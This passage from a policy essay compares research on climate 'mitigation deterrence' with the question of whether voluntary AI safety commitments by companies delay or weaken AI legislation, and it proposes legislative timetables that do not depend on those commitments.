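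That difference was not statistically significant by itself. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk estimated that the information led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant increase. She attributes this to people seeing aerosol injection as a threat and wanting to make it unnecessary.

The finding that people did not reduce their efforts is more convincing than the finding that they increased them. The analysis left out nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, mostly because they had answered too quickly. Some adjustments also used attitudes that people reported after reading about aerosol injection, so what they read could have influenced those answers.

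Other experiments did find a decline in support. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that Americans became less supportive of emission cuts after reading a very optimistic account of geoengineering suggesting that little else would be needed. A more moderate account had no such effect. Markusson and colleagues also cite research in which information about carbon removal appeared to reduce support for climate policies.

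Several larger studies have found little effect in either direction:

- *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. It compared posts about geoengineering with ordinary climate messages from a large American environmental group. The researchers counted "likes" and newsletter sign-ups as signs of interest in climate policy, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024). Responses changed only when the posts used extreme messengers or descriptions.
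- *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* tested 2,284 Americans. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on their donations to climate charities, their clicks on petitions or their stated support for a carbon tax.
- Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 Americans. A balanced description of aerosol injection left average support for eight climate policies almost unchanged. It made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts.

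The newest result suggests that people's reactions to an alternative depend on how well they expect it to work. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, ran a game in which players had to cooperate to reduce climate damage. Solar geoengineering generally led players to do more to cut emissions. But they did less as the technology became more effective and its results more certain, and those who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their efforts.

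These findings are fairly reassuring about solar geoengineering but much less so about AI commitments. Spraying particles into the sky frightens many people, which may offset any temptation to relax about emissions. A promise to test AI models carefully has no comparable downside, and companies present it as good news. It is closer to Raimi and colleagues' optimistic description, except that most companies do not claim such promises are enough. If Cherry and colleagues' result carries over, a commitment that people trust should reduce demand for a law more than one they doubt. Outside audits could then make AI commitments safer but also more likely to displace regulation.

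### Why individuals tell us little about governments

Participants in these experiments did not face the incentives of politicians or coal companies. In an online discussion of Antoan and colleagues' results, the researcher Olaf Corry argued that elites would probably have more influence than public opinion over how geoengineering affects emission cuts. He noted that most Americans already want faster action on climate change and have not got it. Douglas MacMartin, who is less worried about deterrence, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to policy and gave the example of popular gun control measures that never become law. Britain similarly has no frontier AI law, despite strong public support for regulation.

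Merk acknowledged that her experiment did not rule out an effect on policymakers or interest groups. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* similarly warns that individual attitudes reveal little about how companies, industry groups or governments might behave.

Evidence from people closer to government is more worrying but also weaker. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry, 2024) surveyed people who had attended the United Nations climate summits of 2021 and 2022. About 46% expected that adding aerosol injection to the negotiations would make it harder to meet the Paris Agreement's emission targets. Among those who opposed using it even in a climate emergency, 68% said one reason was that it would weaken emission cuts. However, only 871 people took part, a response rate of 4.4%, and many of them were observers rather than government representatives. Their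 answers about the negotiations were also predictions, which the survey could not test.

Real policy decisions would be better evidence. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) describes how governments for years approved new coal plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready". The prospect of capturing the emissions later helped to justify building the plants. This case is closer to reliance on an AI commitment than solar geoengineering is, because the safeguard applied to the same plant that produced the emissions. But governments that wanted coal power might have approved the plants anyway.

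*Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues instead that the feared weakening of emission cuts did not happen, citing experiments on fertilising the ocean with iron and British climate policy in the 2010s. Britain did strengthen its legal target in 2019, from an 80% cut by 2050 to net zero. But a net-zero target also lets carbon removal balance some of the remaining emissions, so the 2019 change can be used as evidence for either side.

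McLaren (2016) noted in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management* that deterrence remained difficult to detect in practice. Climate research therefore explains in detail how a promise might weaken policy, but it offers no proven cases that would make it more likely that displacement occurred in AI.

### Testing the comparison

Both kinds of promise are uncertain to be delivered, and both suit those who would otherwise pay for stricter measures. Fossil fuel companies would lose money from rapid emission cuts, and AI developers would bear the direct costs of compulsory testing or a power to block their models. Politicians who want to avoid a dispute with either industry also benefit, because they can cite the promise.

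A promise can also influence more than one decision. OpenAI's letter against California's SB 1047 cited commitments that it had made to the White House. This loosely resembles an imagined offset, with one promise available as a reason for inaction in several places. The differences affect how likely displacement is and how much damage it would do:

| Feature | Climate technologies | AI safety commitments | Effect on displacement |
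|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Researchers, governments and companies, often outside the fossil fuel industry | The companies that a law would regulate | More likely |
| What they promise | Usually a different technology | A weaker form of the safeguards a law could require | Could go either way |
| Whether a law can adopt it | Yes, but it would still not cut emissions at source | Yes, as in California's SB 53 | Less likely to stop a law, more likely to weaken it |
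| How people can detect a shortfall | By counting tonnes against a target | No agreed measure of safety | More likely to last |
| What happens after a delay | Carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the air | A late law can still bind companies | Less lasting harm, but waiting is easier |

AI companies can adjust their promises to the threat of regulation. A developer that fears a testing law can offer tests of its own, as Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts, whereas a researcher developing a carbon removal machine has no direct control over how strict climate policy will be. But the companies' obvious interest in avoiding regulation can also make lawmakers distrust their promises, and senators such as Brian Schatz questioned them for that reason.

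A more important difference is that the voluntary commitments resemble the law they might displace. Even when carbon removal works, a coal plant keeps running and the power company does not learn how to operate without coal. An AI company that tests its models, however, has already done part of what a testing law would require. That can make the law seem less necessary, but it can also lead legislators to codify the practice, as they did with SB 53.

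Because legislators can write voluntary commitments into law, the commitments are less likely to prevent legislation entirely than the climate comparison suggests. The greater danger is that legislators copy the companies' promises and require nothing more. The rough equivalent in climate policy is a government that sets a weaker emissions target because it expects carbon removal to cover the rest.

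Climate officials can count emissions and removals in the same unit, which makes failures visible but also lets a company buy removal credits instead of cutting its own emissions. AI policy has no equivalent of this formal exchange, because AI safety has no such unit and nobody can calculate how much regulation a company's safety test replaces. But without a measure, a government that waits for voluntary commitments to fail may never see a clear shortfall. Britain's test of confidence in voluntary measures had this weakness because it was undefined.

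Delay is usually easier to repair in AI policy than in climate policy. A law passed in 2028 could require tests of every model released after it took effect, and of older models that companies still operate. An emissions law passed that year would not affect carbon dioxide already emitted, much of which will warm the planet for centuries. This difference makes displacement less harmful but no less likely, and officials may even be more willing to wait if they think they can always legislate later.

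The climate comparison is most useful for the exceptional cases in which delaying regulation closes off options. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later law can recover every copy. If a model causes a catastrophe during the delay, a law passed afterward comes too late for the victims. An industry that has grown richer in the meantime may also be harder to regulate.

### The closer comparison

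Self-regulation in other industries is a better guide than mitigation deterrence to whether AI commitments displace laws. In those cases, as with AI, companies offered to restrain themselves while legislators considered forcing them to. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments included government officials, and the American online privacy case involved a real decision by a regulator. Research on mitigation deterrence has found nothing as close to the AI cases. Companies' ability to influence the eventual law, which is central to AI policy, is only marginal to the geoengineering experiments.

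Climate research helps explain how a promise can have an effect before anyone delivers on it. Studies of Responsible Care could compare the emissions of members and non-members, but a frontier AI commitment may influence a government months before a company tests the first model it covers. Similarly, an expected technology can influence an emissions target decades before anyone builds it.

The comparison also suggests a precaution. Some climate researchers want separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal, so that governments cannot use a promise of one to excuse a shortfall in the other. A minister responsible for AI could similarly publish a timetable for legislation that does not depend on how well the voluntary commitments are working. Companies could still shape the content of the law by showing which safeguards work, but their promises would no longer be a reason to postpone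 it.
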